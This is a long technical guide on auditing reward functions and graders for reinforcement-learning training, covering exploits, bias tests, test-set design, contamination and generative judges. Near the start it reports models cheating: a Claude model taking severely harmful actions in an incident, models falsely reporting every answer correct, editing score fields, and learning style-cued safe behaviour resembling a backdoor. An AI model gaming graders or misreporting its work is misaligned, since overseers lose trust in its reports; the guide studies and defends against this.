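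Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its real incidents, but says they were not the only cause. Its later investigation found mixed support for this. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, had ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found no definitive root cause in the model's training for this biased reasoning, and the rate of such reasoning did not rise during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that its investment in quality control prevented something worse, so the outside review it has commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI systems, will be useful.

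A study from IBM and the University of Notre Dame found that cheating can spread in smaller experiments too. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the work, which the team presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers built four training games with loopholes:

- Models saw harmful and harmless requests written in different styles, and learned to use the style to decide when to behave safely.
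- Models graded their own answers. When audits were rare, they learned to report that every answer was correct.
- Models wrote summaries for a score based on word overlap, and the stronger models raised the score with less useful summaries.
- Models submitted code in a file that also contained a score, and learned to change the score.

Models cheated in almost every setting without being told to. Those that had learned one exploit generally found others faster, and a model trained on a cheater's outputs also cheated more. This last finding matters to a company that uses its ticket agent's conversations to train another model. The game with two writing styles also resembles an unintended backdoor. For example, if the harmful requests in a purchased dataset are mainly in formal English, formal English may become the cue for safe behaviour.

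IBM says this problem can arise even when the reward function is correct, but the reward functions in at least two of the games seem incorrect, because they rely on the model's own grade or on a score field that the model can edit. Eshuijs and colleagues, discussing what appear to be the same games, also note that most of them don't test harm that safety training would make a model resist. The study is therefore better evidence that cheating transfers between tasks than that cheating leads to the kind of attacks seen in Hacker-Opus.

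### Screening the finished model

Ordinary behavioural tests largely missed what had happened to Hacker-Opus. This is a serious problem for a platform that screens only the finished model, as OpenAI did with its 13 content categories. Hacker-Opus mostly misbehaved when it had a task, a grader and a way to cheat, and a content screen provides none of these.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had a similar gap. They did not detect the behaviour seen in the company's real incidents, and none included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such an exercise. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The test clearly separates the models, but Anthropic built it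 already knowing what to look for.

A buyer can copy the design on a small scale by giving the model tasks it can't complete honestly, both before and after training. For the ticket agent, one such task is a refund it has no authority to approve, with a visible score for closing the ticket. Another should be unrelated to customer service, such as a programming task with contradictory tests and an editable results file. If the agent cheats more often on the programming task after training, the damage has probably spread beyond tickets, and correcting the ticket reward won't by itself repair the model.

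## Whether equally good outputs get equal scores

A grader is biased if it systematically gives different scores to outputs that are equally good by the intended standard. Suppose a bank trains an agent to answer questions about loans, and two of its answers give the same correct advice, but the grader nearly always gives a higher score to the one with bullet points. The grader is biased unless the task justifies the difference, as it would if the bank had asked for bullet points because its customers read the answers on their phones. Random error isn't bias because it doesn't consistently favour either version.

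A reward function may score an answer lower because of its dialect or the customer's gender or nationality. It may also be biased by the answer's form, such as its length, confidence, flattery or formatting. Biases about people can make the trained agent serve some customers worse than others, while biases about form usually affect everyone.

### How a small gap becomes a strong signal

Suppose all eight rollouts for a task give equally good answers. Four have bullet points and score 0.74, and the other four score 0.70. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so GRPO gives the bulleted answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1. These are the same advantages it would give to four right and four wrong answers if the grader scored right answers 1 and wrong answers 0.

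The bias matters much less when the answers also differ in quality. If half of each kind were wrong and a wrong answer lost 0.60, the advantages would be about 1.06 and 0.93 for the right answers and −0.93 and −1.06 for the wrong ones. Bullet points would then change an answer's advantage by about 0.13 instead of 2. A bias about form therefore matters most on tasks where the policy's answers are all about equally good, and its influence may grow as the policy improves.

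GRPO removes a bias that raises every score in a group equally. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, gave a reward model identical answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person described. The answers scored about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white person or a man. This constant preference cancels out because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

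But the size of the gap depended on which prompt an answer had been written for. Answers scored higher under the version they were written for, by 0.33 for the white version but only 0.15 for the black version. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to answers tailored to the stated group, and GRPO can reinforce such tailoring.

Demir and colleagues then used this reward model to train a small model that initially treated the groups much alike, because it had been fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. Ordinary GRPO made its answers more helpful but also widened the differences between groups. Four modified training methods slowed the widening, but none prevented it. Starting with a fair model therefore gives little protection against a biased reward function.

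### The paired test

To test for a bias, an auditor takes an output, changes one feature while keeping the quality the same, and scores both versions. For pair *i*, the difference is

dᵢ = r(x, changed outputᵢ) − r(x, original outputᵢ)

The auditor reports the mean difference over *n* pairs with a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the mean ± 1.96 *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose bullet points raise the score by 0.04 on average and *s* is 0.15. With 200 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 pairs, it runs from about −0.03 to 0.11, which includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

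The auditor should also compare the mean difference with the usual spread of scores within a group, since GRPO divides by that spread. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in the mean. In the race test by Demir and colleagues, the mean difference was 0.24, but the mean absolute difference was 0.51.

The test doesn't work if the edit also changes the answer's quality, as when a language model asked to lengthen an answer also corrects its grammar. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by rewriting each answer twice. A model first rewrites the answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it, and the auditor compares the two rewrites. Both versions therefore share the changes the model tends to make, such as corrected grammar. As with Reward Auditor, people should still read a sample of the pairs.

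Another way to avoid the problem is to compare unedited answers. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) samples 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the mistake, then compares their average scores. On a significant share of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. However, the two sets of answers may also differ in other ways.

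A paired test also can't find a bias that nobody thought to test for. In a broader search, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were.

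They also compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with votes from a public website. The voters ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the average rank across the models was 6,591. The researchers suspect that training against harmful content taught the models to give lower scores to any mention of certain groups. The voters weren't a representative sample, and a one-word answer is very different from an agent's rollout, so I would use the results to choose which possible biases to check with paired tests, not as measurements of bias.

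### Biases about people

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. It used fixed rules to translate 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, from mainstream English. The models' accuracy at choosing the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the 17. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured revealing it when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

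All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than its translation into African American Language, mostly by a wide margin. This result is less convincing because the translations weren't always natural. One contained "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could reasonably treat as a spelling mistake. On 2,365 pairs written by people, only six models significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured African American Language. Those pairs were mostly social media posts with no prompt, so they aren't a reliable test either. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence of bias, since both answers in each comparison went through the same translation.

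In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on preference data and then added a sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of an answer. One model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, scored an answer with this sentence higher than the identical answer without it 98.8 percent of the time. When the researchers added the sentence only to the worse answer in each pair, the model's accuracy fell from 79 to 61 percent.

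Much of this effect is unrelated to gender, because "I am a man." also beat no sentence at all about 93 percent of the time. The model seems to have scored answers with personal openings higher. But there is also a gender gap, since "woman" beat "man" in about 90 percent of direct comparisons. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that models favour men, so an auditor should test for differences in both directions. Since the sentence is part of the answer, a policy could also exploit the bias by learning to open every answer with it.

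Such biases come from the preference data and the language model used to build the reward model. Kumar and colleagues found that different base models had different preferences before training but similar ones after training on the same Reddit data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data, which contained machine-written answers, preferred answers without an added sentence. These results suggest that the data is the main source.

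In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". They then trained a reward model from each family on identical data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs.

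These preferences count as bias if nobody intended them, because neither "freedom" nor "love" is the correct answer to what the greatest thing is. They may not matter for a coding agent, but they could affect one that advises people on whether to take a job far from their families. Buyers should therefore ask suppliers which base model they used and where their preference data came from.

### Biases about form

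Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect models' preferences. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases overall. For reward models, the rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness but about 15 percent for lists. Reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, so most of that preference may be justified. Without the human judgements, the preference for lists would have looked like one of the worst biases.

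Some newer reward models penalize length instead of rewarding it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer, a concise right answer and the same right answer padded to about 480 words. An older model was more likely to choose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose it when it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias. Even if a supplier says it has corrected for length, the buyer should test for bias towards both longer and shorter answers.

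Fein and colleagues also found that the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer began with an expression of doubt. A hedged right answer may deserve a somewhat lower score than a direct one, but it shouldn't score below a wrong answer. In another test, where the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the models scored the user's answer higher between 24 and 63 percent of the time.

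Scores also correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. A policy that writes in a favoured style may therefore get higher rewards than its answers deserve.

A buyer with access to the weights can use a simple repair from the same study, which finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a bias and removes it. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer position with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark, but the biases for flattery and writing style were too entangled with useful signals to remove this way.

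Repairing one bias can make another worse during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token it wrote. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty caused neither problem, which suggests that the model compensated for shorter answers by sounding more certain. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a similar substitution. After any repair, a buyer should also test the biases that the repair wasn't meant to change.

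### Rubrics and agents

A rubric can block some biases by limiting what the reward function can measure. In an experiment in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers added increasing amounts of gender bias to preference labels. Policies trained with ordinary reward models made increasingly biased hiring recommendations, and the effect spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with rubric-based rewards changed little. The rubric could record whether an answer treated comparable people differently, but it could not express which gender should benefit. This protection depends on the criteria, and a rubric with a criterion for "confident tone" would still reward overconfidence. The model that applies the rubric can also add its own biases, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that the trained policy inherits them.

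A buyer can deliberately add a bias to the reward function to find out how large the bias must be before a policy exploits it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus of adjustable size to a judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature.

There is much less evidence on graders for agents. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) checked whether an evaluator of agents favoured long or complicated attempts. In 56 attempts, longer and more complex ones were less likely to succeed, and the paper concludes that the evaluator was unbiased. That conclusion doesn't follow, because stuck agents tend to take more steps, so long attempts could fail more often even if the evaluator slightly favoured length. A paired test would add harmless extra steps to the record of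 a successful attempt and score it again.

### Who decides what counts as bias

Some suppliers intend a preference that a platform would call a bias. The reward in *ASTRA* (2026), a system for training agents to use tools, deliberately favours fewer tool calls. It combines the share of subtasks solved with the number solved per call:

reward = 2 × share solved × solved per call / (share solved + solved per call)

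An agent that solves all four subtasks in four calls scores 1, while one that needs eight calls scores 0.67. The supplier can reasonably say that the eight-call run is worse because tool calls cost money. But an agent that solves only three subtasks in three calls scores 0.86, so an incomplete job can score higher than a complete one. A platform that mainly cares about finished work could reasonably object to that.

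Preferences about people are harder to settle. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models favoured mainstream English replies to prompts in African American Language. They consider this harmful, but they also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. They argue that the speakers should have a say in the decision. The bank might reply that it knows its customers and wants all its answers in one style. The platform might answer that the customers disadvantaged by that style never agreed to it.

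Demir and colleagues had to make such decisions for 2,582 pairs of prompts. They decided that race shouldn't change cooking instructions, that gender should change a list of notable female or male filmmakers, and that either approach was acceptable for advice before a blind date. They call these labels contestable, and they don't plan to release their scoring rubrics because they don't want to present their judgements as the truth.

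"Fair" has several technical meanings. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train reward models to meet any of three standards. Demographic parity requires similar scores across groups, equalized odds requires similar error rates, and counterfactual fairness requires that changing only a person's group leaves the score unchanged. If the bank's current agent gives worse answers to one group, an accurate grader will give that group lower scores on average, so it would fail demographic parity even if it met the other two standards.

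The result of a fairness test also depends on how the tester asks the questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate fairness, shows that the same model can pass under one plausible test procedure and fail under another. A supplier reporting that a reward function passed a fairness test should therefore say which standard and procedure the test used.

Before the paired tests, the supplier should also list every preference it intends and roughly how large each should be. Suppose the bank declares a bonus of 0.04 for bullet points, and the tests show that bonus plus another 0.04 for answers to men. The bank and the platform can then treat the second preference as a fault without arguing about whether the bank intended it. If the bank declares both, the platform will know what it is being asked to train, but it should still refuse.

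## What a representative test set can show

The checks for errors, exploits and bias all need cases to run on, and their results apply only to similar cases. A test set for a reward function is a collection of tasks and outputs, each with the verdict the reward function should give. Buyers often ask for a "representative" test set, but they also need to specify what it should represent.

Suppose a travel company supplies a grader for an agent that books trips, changes bookings and arranges refunds. The test set could represent customers' requests, the agent's current answers, or the answers it will give after thousands of updates on this grader's scores. The company can sample requests from its records, and the platform can sample current answers by running the agent on those requests. Nobody can sample the trained agent's answers beforehand, because they depend on what the grader rewards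 during training.

Testers sometimes leave out the current policy's answers too, since it is easier to download another model's answers with labels attached, but accuracy on those downloaded answers can be misleading. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and measured each one's accuracy on answers from a public dataset and on answers from the policy they were about to train. The reward model that was most accurate on the public answers (76.2 percent) was the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7 percent), and the one that was least accurate on the public answers (63.0 percent) was the most accurate on the policy's own (66.0 percent). Reward models that were accurate only on the public answers gave poor training results and tended to cause reward hacking.

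The answers that training will produce don't exist yet, so a tester can only use substitutes, such as outputs from a model told to cheat or from a short pilot run.

### Building the set

If 5 percent of the travel company's requests concern refunds, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of them. It is better to divide the requests into groups, called strata, by task and customer type, and to take enough cases from each. The tester can then estimate accuracy in ordinary use by weighting each stratum by its real share of requests. Suppose the grader is right on 99 percent of bookings, 95 percent of changes and 70 percent of refunds, which make up 80, 15 and 5 percent of requests. The weighted accuracy is 97 percent, while a plain average of the three figures is 88 percent. Neither figure shows that the grader is wrong on 30 percent of refunds, so the supplier should report accuracy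 for each stratum separately.

Some kinds of failure are so rare in real data that testers have to construct them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that check whether a search agent's answer rests on independent sources and deals properly with conflicts between them. It examines 256 attempts by Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had passed the service's own check of the final answer. In 33.2 percent, the agent cited several pages that traced back to a single source. But hardly any real attempts tested the harder judgements, such as how an answer weighs one source against another.

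The researchers therefore kept real questions and retrieved documents, added a document where a case needed one, and rewrote the answers to produce nine kinds of outcome. They made the added documents resemble the real ones, since a grader might otherwise learn to spot them. One language model screened 1,856 cases, and two others worked through the full decision for each of those that passed. Human experts then removed 332 cases because they disagreed with the verdicts and 226 because almost every grader got them right, which left 1,160. Removing easy cases makes graders easier to compare, but it also means that accuracy on the remaining cases does not estimate accuracy in use.

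The outputs should vary in quality and come from several models, or the test may only measure whether the grader can tell one model's style from another's. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public test of reward models, uses answers from 20 models to 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent on these. One part has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores "red" and "green" about equally and puts both above any wrong answer. Agent tasks often have several good solutions too, so a buyer can include, for example, two equally good itineraries for the same trip.

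The set also needs known bad outputs. For the travel agent, these could include a message that confirms a refund the agent never made, a long, polite answer that books the wrong date, and every exploit found in an earlier audit.

OpenAI documents a simple way to check a model grader with such a set. Experts rank several answers to the same task, and the customer checks that the grader's scores put them in the same order. The customer then adds edge cases as they turn up. Three ranked answers give three comparisons. A grader that only rewards length will pass all three if the better answers are longer, so some of the bad answers should be long. Customers should keep their own copy of the test, because OpenAI is phasing out the platform that stored such tests.

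Experts disagree with each other, and the tester should measure by how much. Two experts grade the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two people who pass most outputs will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts each pass 80 percent of the outputs, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so observed agreement of 85 percent gives a kappa of only 0.53. When experts disagree this much, a report that the grader is 99 percent accurate means little, because nobody knows the right verdicts that precisely. The tester should first find out why the experts disagree. Often the instructions don't cover some common situation. Deleting the disputed cases would make the test easier than the real work.

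### What 300 correct verdicts establish

If a grader's true rate of false rewards is *p*, the chance that it correctly rejects all 300 bad outputs in a test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on *p* after an error-free test is about 1 percent. For *n* error-free cases, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

Even a 1 percent error rate can produce many false rewards during training. If a run produces 500,000 failed rollouts of the same kind as those in the test, a 1 percent error rate would mean 5,000 false rewards. The actual number may be far lower, but the test results are also consistent with 5,000.

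| Error-free cases | 95 percent upper bound | False rewards this allows in 500,000 failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 48,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 15,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 |

AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* repeats the Nova guide's advice to start with 100 to 200 examples. A test of that size is a reasonable way to catch common faults. A fault that affects 5 percent of cases has a more than 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 cases. But a test this small will usually miss a fault that affects one case in 1,000.

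The bound is much weaker for small groups. Suppose 30 of the 300 cases come from customers who write in Portuguese. Even if the grader gets all 30 right, its false-reward rate for these customers could be as high as 9.5 percent. If their cases make up a tenth of the failed rollouts, the grader could give them about 4,800 false rewards, nearly as many as the bound for the whole run.

Overall accuracy can also hide errors that the test did find. If the grader wrongly passes six outputs and all six are in Portuguese, its accuracy is 98 percent overall but 80 percent on the Portuguese cases. Its true accuracy on Portuguese could be from about 61 to 92 percent, so the company should collect more Portuguese cases before training.

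These figures assume independent cases. Ten answers to each of 30 requests make 300 outputs, but if the grader misunderstands a request, it may misjudge all ten answers to it. At worst, the tester has only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is 9.5 percent again. More requests are usually a better use of the experts' time than more answers to the same requests.

The arithmetic also holds only if the policy's outputs stay the same during training, but training is meant to change them. Theorists have proved that a reward model with a very small average error on its test distribution can produce a policy that falls far short of the best achievable result.

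### Whether test scores predict training results

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* with their performance in two uses. One was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt, and the correlation between test score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. A buyer who only wants to select answers can therefore learn a lot from the test.

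*RewardBench 2* also trained a policy with Proximal Policy Optimization, using 17 of the reward models. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark all brought the policy to around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different starting model than the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy.

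Malik and colleagues conclude that a good test score is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own starting model, which a buyer can do only if the supplier discloses the recipe. The reported results may also be somewhat better than a buyer would get, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from runs with various settings, and a buyer without an independent measure of quality wouldn't know which checkpoint to keep.

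*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models reflect individual users' preferences, improves on two comparable tests, but its rank correlation with training results is only 0.37.

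*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative reward models that scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three public tests. When each was used to train the same policy, the training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed. The reward model used in the run that collapsed had more often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. On one of the public tests, 59 percent of its correct verdicts came with reasoning that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40 percent for the other model. In the paper's example, a reward model correctly ranks a kind reply to someone upset about a failed presentation higher, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with that reward model could learn to write lists instead of kind replies. This is only one pair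 of reward models, but it shows that recording verdicts alone can miss an important difference.

The same thing happens with agents. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that read a coding agent's whole attempt and estimate whether it fixed the bug. Using them to select among attempts raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. When they were used for training, one led to steady improvement, but the other made training unstable until it collapsed.

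Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every attempt's score. Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measurements. The first, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The two reward models' AUCs differed by 0.095. The second is calibration, which compares scores with actual success rates. If a reward model gives 0.9 to a set of attempts and only 60 percent succeed, it is badly calibrated. The better reward model was about three times as well calibrated as the other.

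In a later experiment, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 15.0 percent of Terminal Bench tasks, compared with 31.3 percent for an agent trained with a well-calibrated one. The poorly calibrated reward model also had a lower AUC, so the experiment can't show which weakness caused the lower score. A buyer can measure both calibration and AUC on the same test set, because both require only scored attempts with known outcomes.

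Many tests of reward models for agents still rely on how well the models pick the best of several attempts. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), for example, introduces a test based on complete tool-using attempts and checks that test by having reward models choose the best of four. This is useful evidence about selection, but the two coding reward models would probably have looked equally good on that measure.

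A reward function that scores well on a test set sometimes also works well in training. Zhao and colleagues trained a small reward model that gave exactly the right grade to 83.9 percent of their constructed cases, then used it to train a policy that wrote answers from a fixed set of retrieved documents. A separate judge model rated the policy's use of evidence at 2.83 out of 7 before training and 4.19 afterwards. Because the policy couldn't choose its own searches, it had fewer ways to exploit the reward than a full search agent would.

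### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A grader can rank every answer correctly and still be nearly useless for training. Suppose the travel grader gives 0.703 to an excellent itinerary, 0.702 to a mediocre one and 0.701 to a poor one, and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. It would pass any test based on rankings, but the policy would get almost the same reward for every itinerary it writes, so the rewards would provide little training signal.

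Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

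One experiment testing the theory used a strong reward model as the true standard and a copy that kept its rankings but compressed its scores. The copy was therefore perfectly accurate, yet a policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of its answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy.

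The correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the one the researchers deliberately flattened, so the exact values mean little. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs. With an inaccurate reward model, the true quality of the answers stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but the answers did not improve as much.

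The size of the effect also depends on the training method. The main experiments used a method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of scores within a group. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO too, but its division would restore the size of the gaps in the itinerary example and also magnify noise. If the grader's score for the same itinerary varies by 0.01 from one run to the next, the noise is several times larger than the real differences, and GRPO would mostly reinforce itineraries that scored higher by chance.

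Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A grader that clearly separates a weak agent's answers may give nearly the same score to everything a strong agent writes. In the experiments, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy. A supplier therefore can't show in advance that a reward function will work well for training every customer's model. But each buyer can have its own policy answer a few hundred requests several times and look at the spread of scores for each request. AWS recommends a rougher version of this check. It advises customers to teach the untrained model the basics in another way first if its rewards are consistently 0, and says reinforcement learning may be unnecessary if they are above 95 percent. In both cases, scores from a grader that gives only 0 or 1 vary little or not at all.

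### When the supplier has seen the test

A test set loses its value if the supplier has used it, knowingly or not, to build the reward function, a problem called contamination. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) presented a reward model that held first place on RewardBench, along with the roughly 80,000 preference pairs used to train it. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) reports that Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, then found that some of this data accidentally overlapped with the test set. The Skywork team released a second version without the overlapping examples. Outsiders could find the problem only because the team had published its data.

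The largest version in the team's next series was trained on 40 million pairs and beat earlier reward models on almost every public test. The team did not publish the series' training data, so Wang looked for contamination indirectly. Some questions in JudgeBench, one of those tests, end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times. Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which answer is right. Four related reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points, but the one trained on 40 million pairs lost 13.6, falling from 80.5 to 66.9 percent, below a version trained on less data.

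The comparison covers only 154 questions, so 13.6 points is 21 questions, and Wang doesn't treat it as proof that the model had seen the test. The model may have learned the test's format from similar material instead. Either way, its high score depended partly on wording that real tasks won't contain. Buyers can use this method on any public test by changing details that shouldn't matter and comparing the drop in score with other reward models' drops.

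Suppliers often search their training data for strings of words that also occur in the test, but a paraphrase gets past such a search (*BAITBENCH*, 2026). Contamination can also occur when training and test cases come from the same source, or when someone uses the same test repeatedly. Repeated use is a particular risk when a buyer and supplier work together. If the buyer sends back the six cases that the grader got wrong, the supplier can fix those six without fixing the underlying fault. The next run will then show 300 correct verdicts, but the 1 percent bound no longer applies, because the supplier chose the repair to pass those cases.

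A buyer should therefore write its own cases and divide them into batches before the first test. It can share the failures from one batch so the supplier can fix the grader, then test the repaired grader on a batch the supplier has never seen. If the supplier runs the grader on a remote endpoint, it receives every case during the test and could keep a copy, so each batch can serve as an unseen test only once.

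## Using a generative reward model as a second judge

Experts can label a few hundred outputs, but a training run may produce hundreds of thousands. A generative reward model is a language model, so it can read many more outputs than experts can. It can also judge meaning, which most scoring programs can't. Suppose an insurer wants to train an agent to summarise car-accident claims, and supplies a short grading program that checks for the date, the policy number and both drivers' names. A summary that includes these details but blames the wrong driver gets full marks. A language model that reads the claim alongside the summary will probably catch the error, so the buyer could use one as a second judge. But the second judge also makes mistakes, and it may miss some of the same errors as the grading program.

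### How a generative reward model works

A generative reward model receives the task, the output and sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. It writes an analysis, then gives a score, answers yes or no, or picks the better of two outputs. An ordinary reward model computes a score directly from its internal activations, without writing an analysis.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to check solutions to mathematics problems step by step and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes", averaged over K separately written analyses:

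score = (1/K) × Σₖ P(Yes | problem, solution, analysis k)

The generative reward model used 32 analyses. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20 percent off for buying both. The solution gave the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. An ordinary reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999, but the generative one calculated the price itself and gave a score of 0.0015. When the generative model chose the best of several solutions to each school mathematics problem, the share of problems solved rose from 73 to 93.4 percent.

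Judging work that has no single right answer also requires criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles suited to the request, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. It repeats this several times and adds up the scores. With eight samples, each answer's total falls between 8 and 80, which can separate answers that would tie on a single score. Accuracy depends heavily on the principles. In an early experiment on hard chat comparisons, the open model Gemma-2-27B was correct 59.1 percent of the time without principles, 64.0 percent with principles it had written itself, and 68.0 percent with principles already known to lead to correct verdicts.

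Written reasoning can make a small dedicated reward model more accurate. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained three 8-billion-parameter models on the same labelled preferences and tested them on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The ordinary reward model scored 74.4 percent, a basic generative one scored 76.9 percent, and the GRAM-R² model, which also learned to reason from a large amount of unlabelled data, scored 81.0 percent. Taking a vote over 16 samples added only 0.6 points, because voting removes random variation but not mistakes the model makes every time.

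Large general-purpose models do even better, with no special training. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each matched about 96 percent of JudgeBench's labels, even with Gemini's built-in reasoning switched off.

### What a second judge can do

The most direct way to use the judge is to have it score the same outputs as the supplier's function. The buyer has its own policy attempt a few hundred tasks several times and runs both graders on the results. Because the graders may use different scales, the best comparison is how they rank the attempts at each task, which is also what matters most for GRPO. People then read the attempts on which the graders disagree. The judge shouldn't see the supplier's score, which could influence its verdict.

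A judge can also read the supplier's code or rubric. The buyer should tell it what to look for, such as a default score after a crash or a missing check on the reference answer, and ask for an input that triggers each suspected flaw. The buyer can then run that input, which matters because judges are unreliable at predicting what code will do, as the failed repairs in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* showed. Of the judge's verdicts that a new test would block an exploit, 61 could be checked by running the code, and only 31 of those were right. Even when an automatic check first removed tests that rejected the correct fix, only 26 of 42 were right.

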